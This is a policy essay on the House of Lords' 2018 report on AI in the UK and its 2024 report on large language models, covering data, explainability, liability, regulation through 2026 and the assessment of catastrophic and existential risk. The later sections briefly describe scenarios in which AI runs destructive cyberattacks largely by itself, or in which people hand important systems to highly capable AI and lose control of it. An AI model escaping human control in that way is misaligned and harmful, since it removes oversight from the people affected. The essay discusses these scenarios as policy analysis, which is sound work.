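# The House of Lords inquiries into AI: the 2018 report and the 2024 report on large language models

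## How the 2018 inquiry worked and what it found

Two committees of the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament, have published wide-ranging reports on artificial intelligence. The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK* in 2018, when most people encountered AI as a voice assistant, a film recommendation or a fraud alert from the bank. The Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* in February 2024, after ChatGPT had made the public familiar with large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and generate language. Both committees asked what Britain could gain from AI and what it should guard against, and had to decide how seriously to take warnings that the technology might one day threaten human survival.

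### How a Lords inquiry runs

A select committee is a group of members of one House of Parliament who investigate a subject and publish recommendations. They call for written evidence, question witnesses at hearings and agree a report. The government department responsible for the subject must then send a written reply, known as the government response, and the House debates the report. Neither the report nor the debate binds ministers, who may accept a recommendation, reject it, or welcome it without acting on it.

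The 2018 committee existed for only one inquiry, whereas the Communications and Digital Committee is permanent and can return to a subject if its members are dissatisfied with the response. The Liaison Committee, which oversees the Lords' other committees, therefore followed up the 2018 committee's work and published *No Room for Complacency* in December 2020. Peers debated that follow-up in May 2022, according to Hansard (2022), the official record of parliamentary debates.

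The Lords set up the committee on 29 June 2017 to study the economic, ethical and social implications of progress in AI. It had 13 members and was chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. The committee called for evidence on 19 July and received 223 written submissions, then heard 57 witnesses over 22 sessions between October and December. Members also visited the AI company DeepMind and researchers in Cambridge, and took a lesson in programming a neural network. The committee published its report on 16 April 2018. Ministers replied on 28 June, and Parliament's notice of the reply, *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), promised a debate. Clement-Jones opened that debate on 19 November with a non-binding motion that the House "takes note" of the report (Hansard, 2018).

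### The policy already under way

Government policy on AI changed while the committee was sitting. On 15 October 2017, as the hearings were beginning, the computer scientist Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, then chief executive of the AI company BenevolentAI, published a review for ministers with 18 recommendations for growing the industry. Six weeks later the government responded in its Industrial Strategy, a plan for raising productivity that made AI and data one of four "Grand Challenges". The new policy included an AI Council to represent industry, a Government Office for AI, and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise on how organisations should use data.

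The committee accepted the government's plan and tried to strengthen it rather than propose a rival. Much of its report consists of jobs for bodies that ministers were still setting up. This made the recommendations easy to act on, but it also made them depend on institutions with no track record.

### Data and who controls it

Much of the committee's reasoning starts from the large amounts of data needed for machine learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns patterns from examples. A company with many users collects data and uses it to improve its product, which attracts more users and brings in more data. Universities, charities and small firms complained that they could not get large, high-quality datasets and struggled to compete. Building such a dataset is expensive. Mercedes Bunz of the University of Westminster gave the example of ImageNet, a collection of around 14 million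 pictures. At its peak, the project employed 48,940 people in 167 countries to sort them.

Some large businesses denied there was a monopoly. The Confederation of British Industry argued that one firm's use of a dataset leaves it intact for others, and that the value lies in the skill of processing it. IBM thought competition authorities could deal with any abuse after it happened. The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence agreed that data is an unusual asset, which people can copy at almost no cost and which often gains value when combined. These properties make it possible for companies to share their data, but the complaint was that they had little reason to. The committee asked the government and the Competition and Markets Authority to review "proactively" how the big technology companies used data and whether they might monopolise it.

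The committee's other remedy was to open up data held by public bodies. Developers had built apps such as Citymapper on live travel information released by Transport for London. The software entrepreneur Mike Lynch warned that the NHS might give away unique records for nothing, and that companies might then hold it "to ransom" when they sold it the finished systems. The committee accepted his concern. It wanted public bodies to release data wherever appropriate while considering its commercial value, and regulators to help them work out what it was worth.

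For more sensitive data, the government planned "data trusts". The Hall-Pesenti review described a data trust as a repeatable set of terms on which organisations could share data, without being a legal entity. Some witnesses, including University College London, had in mind something closer to a co-operative, which people would choose to join and help to govern. The committee at one point credits the co-operative version to the review, but its footnote cites the witnesses. Under the government's plan, the people whose records went into a trust would have had no say in it. The committee asked for some form of representation for them, such as regular consultation.

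### The DeepMind and Royal Free agreement

The committee's main example of a data agreement gone wrong was between DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust. In 2015 they began work on Streams, an app to help clinicians detect acute kidney injury. The trust gave DeepMind personal data on about 1.6 million patients for a trial of the app, and received five years' free use in exchange for testing it. After the transfer came to light, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, investigated. In July 2017 it announced that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act 1998.

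Streams used no AI, but the committee thought the case was relevant because anyone who wanted to train a medical AI system would have to make a similar agreement. Doteveryone, a think tank, saw the case as an example of public bodies lacking the competence to negotiate with technology companies, giving away valuable data and putting patients' trust at risk.

Nobody could say whether five years of free software was a fair price for the Royal Free's data. Hugh Harvey, a radiologist, cited IBM's $1 billion purchase of the American firm Merge Healthcare, which included the records of five to six million patients. That comes to between $170 and $200 a patient, but IBM was also buying a software business, so the figure is a poor guide to what the Royal Free's data would have fetched. Data also gains value as people compile and prepare it. A single record is worth very little, a hospital database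 more, and a dataset prepared for training an algorithm more still. A trust that hands over raw records early may therefore not know how much they could be worth.

Nicola Perrin of the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, confirmed that NHS trusts were each making their own arrangements, and some of the companies across the table had far more experienced negotiators. The committee concluded that there must be "no repeat" of the controversy. It recommended:

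- a national framework for sharing NHS data by the end of 2018, with patients informed and free to opt out;
- a power for the Information Commissioner's Office to review the terms of large data agreements that public bodies were considering;
- consistent digital records across the NHS by 2022.

The last of these was a big request. In 2017, DeepMind Health's independent reviewers said that the NHS was still the world's largest buyer of fax machines.

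### Opaque systems and inherited prejudice

The committee used its strictest language about systems that nobody can explain. Deep learning passes information through many layers of simple processing units, and even the developers often cannot tell which factors produced a given answer. Witnesses disagreed on how much this mattered. Timothy Lanfear of the chip company Nvidia said that people already rely on systems too complex to understand as a whole, and can test them piece by piece. A group from the University of Edinburgh proposed licensing critical systems based on standardised tests of their results, regardless of how they worked internally. Others warned that a rule favouring understandable methods would reduce accuracy, because a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions, is easier to follow than a deep network but can be less accurate.

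The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence considered two remedies for opaque AI systems. Technical transparency means that experts can inspect how a system works, for instance by reading its source code, though the code may not reveal why the system turned down a particular applicant. Explainability means building a system that can give the information and logic behind each decision. The committee preferred explainability for most purposes, but wanted regulators in safety-critical fields to have the power to insist on transparency, even if that made systems somewhat less accurate. It also said that nobody should deploy a system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. It accepted that this might delay the use of deep networks, and warned that regulators might have to prohibit opaque technology in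 sensitive areas of life if companies failed to improve. Taken literally, the explanation requirement would have kept deep networks, the most successful AI method of the day, out of many decisions on loans, medical treatment and criminal sentences.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), due to take effect in May 2018, did not go nearly so far. It gave people some right to challenge automated decisions, but only significant ones in which no human took part. Michael Veale, a researcher at University College London, pointed out that few highly significant decisions are made without a human, because officials mostly use software to support their own judgement.

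An explanation is also of little use to people who do not know that software was involved. The committee wanted consumers to know when AI was making "significant or sensitive decisions" about them, and left industry to devise a voluntary scheme through the AI Council. Advertisers already had a similar scheme, AdChoices, for telling people when an online advert had targeted them, but the committee itself described it as largely ineffective.

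The committee explained how AI systems can learn prejudice from their training data. An employer might train software on its past hiring decisions, and if earlier interviewers had weeded out women or older applicants, the software would learn to do the same. A dataset may misrepresent society or accurately reflect its unfairness, and more representative data fixes only the first problem. One witness cited investigations which found that COMPAS, a system American courts used to rate the risk of reoffending, commonly overestimated that risk for black defendants and underestimated it for white ones. The committee asked for a publicly funded competition to produce tools that would check whether training data was representative and whether a system trained on it was likely to make prejudiced decisions. It also wanted more varied teams of developers, arguing that developers' assumptions influence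 the design.

### Work, skills and finance for small firms

Forecasts of job losses varied so widely that the committee declined to choose among them. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated in 2013 that 47% of American employment was at risk of automation. Economists who looked at the separate tasks within a job got lower numbers. Using that method, the accountancy firm PwC estimated that up to 30% of UK jobs were at high risk by the 2030s, but that new jobs would probably make up the loss. A call-centre technology company predicted that its industry would need 40% fewer people by 2020 and 70% fewer by 2025. Richard Susskind, a writer on the future of the professions, called many such predictions "entirely unreliable". Most of them were based on what machines could technically do rather than what employers would choose to automate.

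Retraining made sense under any of these forecasts, and the committee focused on it. It backed the government's new National Retraining Scheme, which had an initial £64 million for digital and construction skills, and asked industry to match the public money. Susskind had doubts about retraining too, saying that a redundant lorry driver would rarely have the background to simply retrain as a software engineer.

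The shortage of AI specialists was more immediate. Ministers had promised 200 extra PhD places a year, but Pesenti told the committee the country should think in terms of "tens of thousands" within a decade. The committee proposed that business and the state split the cost of more places. It also proposed that the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research, work with the AI Council to develop three- to six-month conversion courses for graduates of other subjects. Finally, it wanted more visas for people who could apply AI but were not world leaders in research.

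The other constraint was money for growth, which British start-ups struggled to raise even when they could find early investors. Several had sold themselves to American companies, including DeepMind, which reportedly sold for £650 million. The committee wanted part of a new £2.5 billion fund at the state-owned British Business Bank reserved for small AI firms ready to expand.

### Superintelligence and the case against new regulation

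The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence worked amid public warnings about AI. In *AI*, an article for the Society for Computers and Law, one of its members recalled Elon Musk's claim that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons and Stephen Hawking's fear that it could end the human race. The committee discussed machines that far surpass human intelligence and decided that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

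This was partly because the committee used "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow systems, which do specific tasks, unless it stated otherwise. It set aside artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, because there had been "little to no progress" towards one. It cited only one submission for that judgement, from the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. The field's history also supported this view, since AI had twice gone through an "AI winter", when researchers failed to deliver what they had promised and enthusiasm collapsed. Some witnesses expected deep learning to level off as well.

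Witnesses including the AI researcher Toby Walsh also said that talk of superintelligence distracted people from nearer problems. Several witnesses feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. People who worked in AI had an obvious interest in a calmer public, and the committee did not fully side with them. It concluded that government should not try to promote an entirely positive view of the technology.

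Nick Bostrom, the best-known advocate of the opposite position, was among the witnesses. He then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and had argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine far more capable than people could escape their control, with fatal results. When the committee discussed the limits of current research, it cited his evidence on a different matter, the lack of common sense in existing systems. It used his institute's submission on the high salaries that drew researchers out of universities and on the automation of fraudulent emails. Slow progress towards general intelligence was a fair reason to deal with other things first, but it did not refute Bostrom's argument about what would happen if a superintelligent machine arrived.

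The committee held that AI-specific regulation was "not appropriate at this stage". *Artificial Intelligence in the UK*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, reported that the committee saw no need for an AI regulator either. The committee thought existing regulators were best placed to handle problems in their own sectors, such as faulty diagnoses in medicine and unfair loans in finance, provided that they had enough money and power. The Royal Society had favoured the same sector-by-sector approach in 2017, and a House of Commons committee had thought it too soon for specific rules in 2016. The GDPR was also about to change the law on personal data, and British AI firms had done well with little direction from government.

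In the meantime, the committee proposed five ethical principles for a cross-sector AI Code, which Parliament listed in *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018). The principles could later underpin legislation if it proved necessary. The committee had called it unacceptable to deploy certain systems without full explanations, but companies could choose whether to comply until a regulator gained the power to stop them.

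## The five principles of the 2018 report and what became of them

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence offered its five principles as a first draft for others to work on. In the committee's order, and slightly reworded, they are:

1. People should develop AI for the common good and the benefit of humanity.
2. AI should operate on principles of intelligibility and fairness.
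3. Nobody should use AI to weaken people's privacy or their rights over their data, whether as individuals, families or communities.
4. Every citizen has a right to an education that helps them to flourish alongside AI, mentally, emotionally and economically.
5. Nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

A company could clearly break the principles on privacy or deception, but it is harder to see how it could break the one on education, because that principle describes a duty of the state.

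### How the AI Code was to work

Companies were already writing their own codes. IBM had three principles, and the accounting-software firm Sage had five. The government had published a draft ethical framework for its data scientists in May 2016, then hardly mentioned it for more than a year. The committee worried that such documents would become a box-ticking exercise. When it asked Timothy Lanfear how Nvidia made sure its staff followed the company's principles, he struggled to answer.

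The committee wanted a single AI Code that both public bodies and private companies could adopt. The new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would draft and promote it, with help from the AI Council and the Alan Turing Institute. The code would include checklists for the people who design and use AI systems, along with practical examples, and some sectors would have their own versions. Organisations would have to consider setting up an ethics advisory board. The centre, or a body like it, could oversee organisations that signed up and in extreme cases withdraw its seal of approval.

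Losing the seal was the only penalty, so a firm that never signed faced no penalty. The investor Eileen Burbidge thought the market would solve this problem, because customers would prefer companies that could show they took ethics seriously. Mike Lynch disagreed, arguing that voluntary measures could not work while people had not agreed on what was acceptable, and that only legislation would work. The committee chose to begin with a voluntary code, which could become the basis for a law if necessary. A trial period would at least have shown which requirements companies could meet before Parliament made them compulsory.

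### Testing the principles on a credit score

Suppose a bank uses a deep network to score mortgage applicants and rejects one of them. The intelligibility principle gives the applicant a strong case for an explanation, especially alongside the committee's strict rule on systems that affect people's lives. If the bank cannot explain the rejection, it should not use the network to score applicants.

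The fairness principle is harder to apply. If 20 out of every 100 applicants in one group would default on a mortgage, and 40 out of every 100 in another, a bank that predicted defaults perfectly would approve 80 people from the first group and 60 from the second. To approve 70 from each, it would have to refuse ten people in the first group who would have repaid and lend to ten in the second who would default. Either policy is arguably fair, and the committee gave no test for choosing between them.

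The privacy principle forbids a bank from using a loan applicant's data unlawfully, which the law already forbade. It does not settle whether the bank may score her on shopping records she agreed to share in the hope of a better rate. The bank could claim to serve the common good by lending more cheaply. A refusal might hurt her, but the bank could avoid the ban on giving AI autonomous power to hurt people by having a clerk approve each decision. If the score was wrong, none of the five principles specifies who should compensate her.

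### The government's reply

Ministers replied in June 2018, in the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018). They readily agreed that general AI regulation would be inappropriate, a position that required no new action from them. UK Research and Innovation, which funds university research, agreed that grant applicants should consider how others might misuse their work, but thought its existing ethics reviews could cover this.

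Ministers neither accepted nor rejected the request for an AI Code. They wrote that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would choose its projects after a public consultation, and that the committee's ideas would be an "invaluable contribution". The two paragraphs containing this reply appear again word for word at the end of the document, as part of the answer to all nine recommendations that involved the centre.

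The government resisted the committee's strict rule on explanations. The health department pointed out that many of the most important medical uses of AI, including diagnosis, would rely on deep learning, and that too much emphasis on transparency could deny patients useful care. It preferred techniques such as counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the result. A bank could tell a mortgage applicant that she would have got the loan with £5,000 less debt, without explaining the whole network. This is useful to her, but it may not reveal whether the system treats people like her unfairly. Ministers also let businesses decide, for the time being, whether to tell consumers that they were using AI.

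The government gave two clear refusals. It would not reserve part of its £2.5 billion investment fund for small AI companies, because the fund could not favour any one sector. It also refused to change its definition of an autonomous weapon. The Lords debate in November 2018 could not overturn any of these answers.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The fifth principle depends heavily on what "autonomous" means. In 2017 the Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which could choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. It classed machines that follow predefined rules as merely "automated". It also said that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. The definition was so demanding that this commitment was easy to keep, and the committee's principle would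 have prohibited almost nothing if the armed forces had read it in the same way.

Other countries mostly defined autonomous weapons by what the human operator does. The United States called a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it could select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Norway's definition was similar. The Dutch definition included weapons that a person had decided to deploy, if nobody could stop the attack after launch. France and Italy had stricter definitions, and France's required a total absence of human supervision, but even these did not require the machine to understand anyone's intentions.

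Alvin Wilby of the defence company Thales gave the example of Israel's Harpy drone, which can loiter over an area and decide which target to attack. It appears to meet the American definition but not the British one. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, thought the Harpy's computer was too simple to be called AI, and that the British definition was so demanding that it was effectively meaningless.

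The committee asked the government to convene military and AI experts to agree within eight months on a definition closer to those of other countries. The Ministry of Defence replied that it had no plans to change its definition, and noted that talks at the United Nations had not yet produced an agreed one. This did not really answer the committee's complaint that Britain's unusual definition was making agreement harder.

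Another Lords committee returned to the definition of autonomous weapons in *Proceed with Caution*, its December 2023 report on AI in weapon systems. By then the government had no operational definition, and argued that a narrow one could soon be out of date. The committee proposed a definition close to the American one, but in February 2024 the government again declined to adopt one. The government's policy is that there must be "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This policy avoids defining autonomy, but leaves a good deal of room to decide what involvement is appropriate.

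### Who is liable when AI causes harm

The 2018 committee dealt with compensation separately from its principles. The law firm Kemp Little explained that English law bases liability on the behaviour reasonably expected of people and the results they could have foreseen. Both are hard to judge when nobody can tell how a system reached its decision. Paul Clarke of the online grocer Ocado said the blame could lie with whoever supplied the data, built the system, validated it or operated it.

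Chris Reed, a law professor, was confident that the courts would always decide whether somebody was liable. But he admitted that getting information from designers abroad could make a case "horribly expensive, slow, and very difficult". Karen Yeung, then at King's College London, replied in effect that by the time a court had decided, somebody would already have suffered harm. The committee could not tell whether the law needed to change. It asked the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, to find out "as soon as possible".

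Ministers welcomed the idea but did not refer the question to the commission. They left the new AI bodies to consider it and consult the commission "as appropriate". In February 2024 the Communications and Digital Committee asked again, this time for a review of liability across the chain of companies that build, adapt and use large language models, but ministers still did not commission one.

The Law Commission eventually took up the subject in a discussion paper, *AI and the Law* (2025), published on 31 July 2025 according to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*. The paper warns that an AI system may in some cases cause harm without any person being liable. But it contains no proposals for reform, and mentions a project on AI liability only as possible future work. A separate project on product liability, which would partly cover AI, was still pending.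 The paper also discusses making AI systems legal persons, an idea some witnesses had raised in 2018, but the commission thought current systems might not be advanced enough to justify it.

The commission helped settle one of the 2018 committee's examples. Its earlier work on self-driving cars led to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which makes the company behind an authorised self-driving system answerable for how the system drives. No equivalent statute covers mortgage decisions or medical diagnoses.

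The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, has published a statement on how existing law deals with harm caused by AI. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the taskforce holds that an AI system cannot be legally responsible, but that people and businesses can be liable for harm linked to its use. This supports Reed's view that the law can cope, though it does not make litigation cheaper. MPs were still not satisfied in November 2026, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI.

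### From the AI Code to the White Paper

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation never produced the AI Code for companies to sign. *No Room for Complacency*, the Liaison Committee's follow-up of December 2020, said it was time to move from deciding what the ethics were to building them into AI systems, and asked the centre to publish national standards for developing and using AI ethically. Ministers replied in February 2021, largely by pointing to work already under way. In December 2021, the centre published a roadmap for "AI assurance", which means checking whether AI systems are trustworthy. It hoped to encourage a market for such checks.

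The government published its own five principles in the 2023 White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. They overlap only partly with those in the 2018 report.

| 2018 principle | Nearest equivalent in the 2023 White Paper |
|---|---|
| Common good and benefit of humanity | None |
| Intelligibility and fairness | Two principles: "appropriate transparency and explainability", and "fairness" |
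| No diminishing of data rights or privacy | No separate principle, though "fairness" includes respect for legal rights |
| Right to education | None |
| No autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive | "Safety, security and robustness", which requires people to manage risks but prohibits nothing outright |
| None | "Accountability and governance" |
| None | "Contestability and redress" |

The White Paper principles are more practical. Under them, a refused mortgage applicant could challenge the decision, and somebody at the bank would have to answer for it. But she could expect only an "appropriate" explanation, where the Lords had wanted a full one. The White Paper also dropped the absolute prohibition.

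The two schemes differ in who applies the principles. Companies would have signed up to the AI Code themselves, whereas the White Paper asked existing regulators to apply its principles in their own sectors, using the powers they already had. Here the government followed the committee's 2018 advice. In the White Paper, the government also expected that Parliament might later require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, but in February 2024 ministers decided to wait. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a member of the 2018 committee, tried to put the White Paper's principles into law through a private member's bill, which would also have created an AI authority. The bill passed the Lords in May 2024 but fell when Parliament dissolved for the general election. He reintroduced it in March 2025, without government support.

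### The global summit

The 2018 committee thought it unrealistic for Britain to talk of leading the world in AI when the United States and China were investing so much more. It saw a better opportunity in ethics. The committee worried about an "arms race" in which countries would neglect safety, and recommended a global summit in London by the end of 2019. Governments, large and small companies, academics and civil society would meet as equally as possible and agree a common framework for ethical AI. Ministers replied by describing their new institutions and AI spending, but did not mention a summit.

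The Paris-based Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development produced a common framework before the committee's deadline. In May 2019 its members, including the UK, adopted AI principles covering human rights, transparency, safety and accountability.

Britain held its summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, under a different prime minister. It concentrated on the dangers of the most advanced models, whereas the committee had wanted a framework for AI in general. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on understanding and managing those dangers together. Getting both powers to sign was the sort of diplomacy the committee had hoped for in 2018. The equal footing was less evident, and more than 100 civil society organisations and experts complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the workers and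 communities most affected by AI.

### UK legislation in late 2026

Neither set of principles had become law by December 2026. The Labour government elected in July 2024 had promised to seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful models but had not passed any. In October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

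Ministers were giving mixed signals. On 12 October, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said, "We will legislate wherever necessary," in a speech published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). In a statement to Parliament the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), he said the government was considering how its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services against new threats. The government soon proposed adding a clause to the bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. These security powers would do little to help someone get an explanation of their credit score.

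On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a new law on the most advanced AI, including a legal duty to test models before release. He said that Britain relied on sector-based oversight (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026). In an interview, he argued that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). His main fear was that Britain would regulate and then lose access to the leading models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). Officials also worried that a new regulator might cause the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American systems.

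The policy is similar to that of 2018, but the reasons for it have changed. Witnesses told the Lords committee that AI was moving too fast for detailed legislation, and that companies might stop calling their products AI to avoid the legislation. Few of those who wanted regulation could say what it should contain. By 2026 MPs had a list of specific gaps to fill, and Reynolds objected that Britain depended on foreign companies that might withhold their products.

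Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His case looks strongest for uses such as lending and medical diagnosis, where companies need British customers and regulators already have authority. It is weaker for models that American companies have not yet released, because Britain mostly depends on those companies for access to them.

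## The 2024 report on opportunity and catastrophic risk

By the time the second committee began work, ministers were paying much attention to the dangers that the first had set aside. The Communications and Digital Committee, chaired by the Conservative peer Baroness Stowell of Beeston, opened its inquiry in July 2023, about seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Members wanted to know how large language models (LLMs) would develop over the next three years and what Britain should do in that time. They heard 41 expert witnesses, read more than 900 pages of written evidence, held round tables with small businesses and visited Google. Michael Wooldridge was their specialist adviser. The 2018 committee had cited his evidence on the lack of progress towards general intelligence.

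The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) describes the timing of regulation as a "Goldilocks problem". Regulation might come too early, as with the Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk in front of each motor car waving a flag, or too late, as with the seatbelt, which was invented in 1885 but which British drivers did not have to wear until 1983. The committee was optimistic about LLMs overall and expected them to matter about as much as the internet.

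### The charge that policy had narrowed

The committee supported the government's general approach to AI, but thought it had recently moved "too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". It based this criticism on a timeline of events in 2023. In April, ministers announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which was meant to build up British capability and encourage the use of safe models. In July, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) disbanded the AI Council, which the 2018 committee had relied on for many of its plans. In September, the taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce, a name chosen to reflect its work on risk, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation lost its advisory board. At the Bletchley summit in November, the government announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute, with about £400 million to spend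 by the end of the decade. The taskforce's earlier work on AI in public services went to officials elsewhere in DSIT.

Wendy Hall, who had co-written the government's 2017 AI review, agreed with the charge. She thought safety was important but said ministers had "pivoted" to "the tunnel of safety and security risks" and were neglecting skills, adoption by industry and support for disrupted sectors.

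Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, replied that the work was still balanced and only the public rhetoric had changed. Ian Hogarth, the technology entrepreneur who chaired the taskforce, defended the new priorities. He saw "a certain urgency to the national security challenge" and wanted to address it before the opportunities. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, admitted that the government's tone had veered between innovation and risk. He said ministers had closed the two advisory bodies to become more agile, and had not lost interest in responsible innovation.

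The budgets support McLean. In March 2023 ministers announced £900 million for a very powerful "exascale" supercomputer and a national AI computing facility, and they added £500 million in November. The total of £1.4 billion was three and a half times what the safety institute was due to receive over the rest of the decade. The committee's timeline is better evidence of ministers' attention than of their spending.

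The committee also argued that Britain could not lead on AI safety for long without successful companies and universities to train and keep experts. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai said that people often learn the skills needed for safety work by building commercial models. This is plausible, but a country can apparently develop expertise in testing models without owning them, if their owners grant access. The AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has since studied more than 30 advanced systems, even though American companies own most of the leading ones.

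### Compute, skills and a sovereign model

The committee's first remedy was more "compute", the hardware, software and infrastructure needed for advanced AI. University researchers could no longer afford much work on LLMs, and the government could not match the technology companies' spending. Microsoft alone was spending £2.5 billion over three years on British data centres. The committee wanted incentives for private investment, and fair access to public machines for researchers and small firms.

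The committee also wanted more help for academics starting companies, including better licensing and ownership terms from their universities. David Barber of University College London called the prospects for AI doctoral funding "alarming" because changes to the system had sharply reduced the number of funded places. The committee asked for a review and worried that universities might turn to Chinese money instead.

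The science secretary, Michelle Donelan (2024), replied in April that the government had already accepted an independent review's recommendations on university spin-out companies. She admitted that public money would support fewer doctoral students in the new round of AI training centres, because of inflation and higher stipends, and hoped that private funding would make up the difference. She also pointed to £1.5 billion committed to compute in 2023. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 dropped some of these commitments. In a debate on 21 November, recorded in Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), Stowell complained that Labour had cancelled the exascale computer in Edinburgh. The science minister, Lord Vallance, answered that exascale and AI computing were different, and that new AI machines in Bristol and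 Cambridge would increase Britain's capacity thirtyfold.

The most ambitious proposal was a "sovereign" LLM for government and public services. The committee considered three ways to get one:

- Buying an existing product would be quick and cheap, but the government would depend on the supplier and have little oversight of its safeguards and use of data.
- Building a model from scratch would give more control, but would require an expensive and risky research project of a kind that governments tend to do badly.
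- Commissioning a developer to build a model to the government's standards, then running it under licence on secure government computers, would avoid the worst of both.

The committee preferred the third option and asked ministers to study whether it was feasible. Departments could then adapt smaller versions for their own work. The research group Epoch estimated that building and maintaining the infrastructure for an LLM would cost $300 million to $600 million, while renting enough computing power to train one might cost $40 million to $100 million.

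Donelan turned down a sovereign LLM for the time being. She wrote that the market was immature and changing quickly, and that developing such a model was not suitable and might not be feasible. Models have improved so much since then that one commissioned in 2024 would soon have been outdated. Britain still depends on foreign suppliers, as the committee had warned it would, though a model for civil servants would have reduced that dependence only slightly.

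### The risk scale

The committee found that people writing about AI risk used few terms consistently. It therefore borrowed a scale from the National Risk Register, the government's public assessment of the emergencies Britain might face.

| Level | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1–8 | 1–17 | £1 million to £10 million |
| Limited | 9–40 | 18–80 | £10 million to £100 million |
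| Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | £100 million to £1 billion |
| Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | £1 billion to £10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Over £10 billion |

The report rated the most immediate security risks as minor to moderate, because it expected LLMs to make existing crimes easier and cheaper rather than create new ones. Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group said that the models made attackers more efficient but had not transformed what they could do. Lyric Jain, whose company Logically tracks disinformation, estimated that Russia's campaign around the 2016 American election had cost at least $10 million, and that a private individual could now produce comparable material for $1,000.

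The committee illustrates the scale with two examples. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 affected 30% of NHS trusts and cost £92 million, which makes it "limited" by cost. Terrorists killed 93 people in England and Wales between April 2003 and March 2021, or about five a year. The toll in a single year would have to be eight times that average to count as "moderate".

The committee was also worried about AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and about disinformation that could leave the public arguing for years over an election result. A scale based on deaths and financial cost understates these harms, because neither has to kill anyone or cost very much.

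The committee described three main ways AI could cause a catastrophe. A model might help someone make and release a biological or chemical agent, an AI system might carry out destructive cyberattacks largely by itself, or a model connected to the power or water supply might suddenly fail. The committee judged such catastrophes "not likely within three years" but could not rule them out. A biological attack would still take expertise, materials and probably sophisticated facilities, and research suggested that nobody yet had the autonomous hacking tools needed for the cyberattacks.

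### Existential risk and the meaning of "highly likely"

The committee treated existential risk, a global threat to human life, as a separate category. In its basic scenario, organisations gradually hand important systems to extremely capable AI to gain an advantage over rivals, and people then lose control of it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the committee that LLMs were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle". He said they could not make and carry out long-term plans, which a machine would seemingly need to do to overcome human resistance. But he could not say with any certainty that researchers would take more than 20 years to fix such shortcomings. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the LLM company Cohere, did "not see a strong existential risk from large language models". The answers are compatible,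 because Blunsom was talking about LLMs and Russell was mostly worried about what might come after them.

The committee concluded that existential risks were "almost certain" not to materialise within three years and "highly likely" not to do so within a decade. British intelligence analysts use these phrases with fixed meanings. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets their standards, publishes a "probability yardstick" that gives each phrase an approximate range of probabilities.

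| The committee's judgement | Range on the yardstick | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk "almost certain" not to materialise within three years | 95–100% | Up to 5% |
| Existential risk "highly likely" not to materialise within ten years | 80–90% | 10–20% |
| A "remote chance" of existential risk, with no date | 0–5% | Up to 5% |

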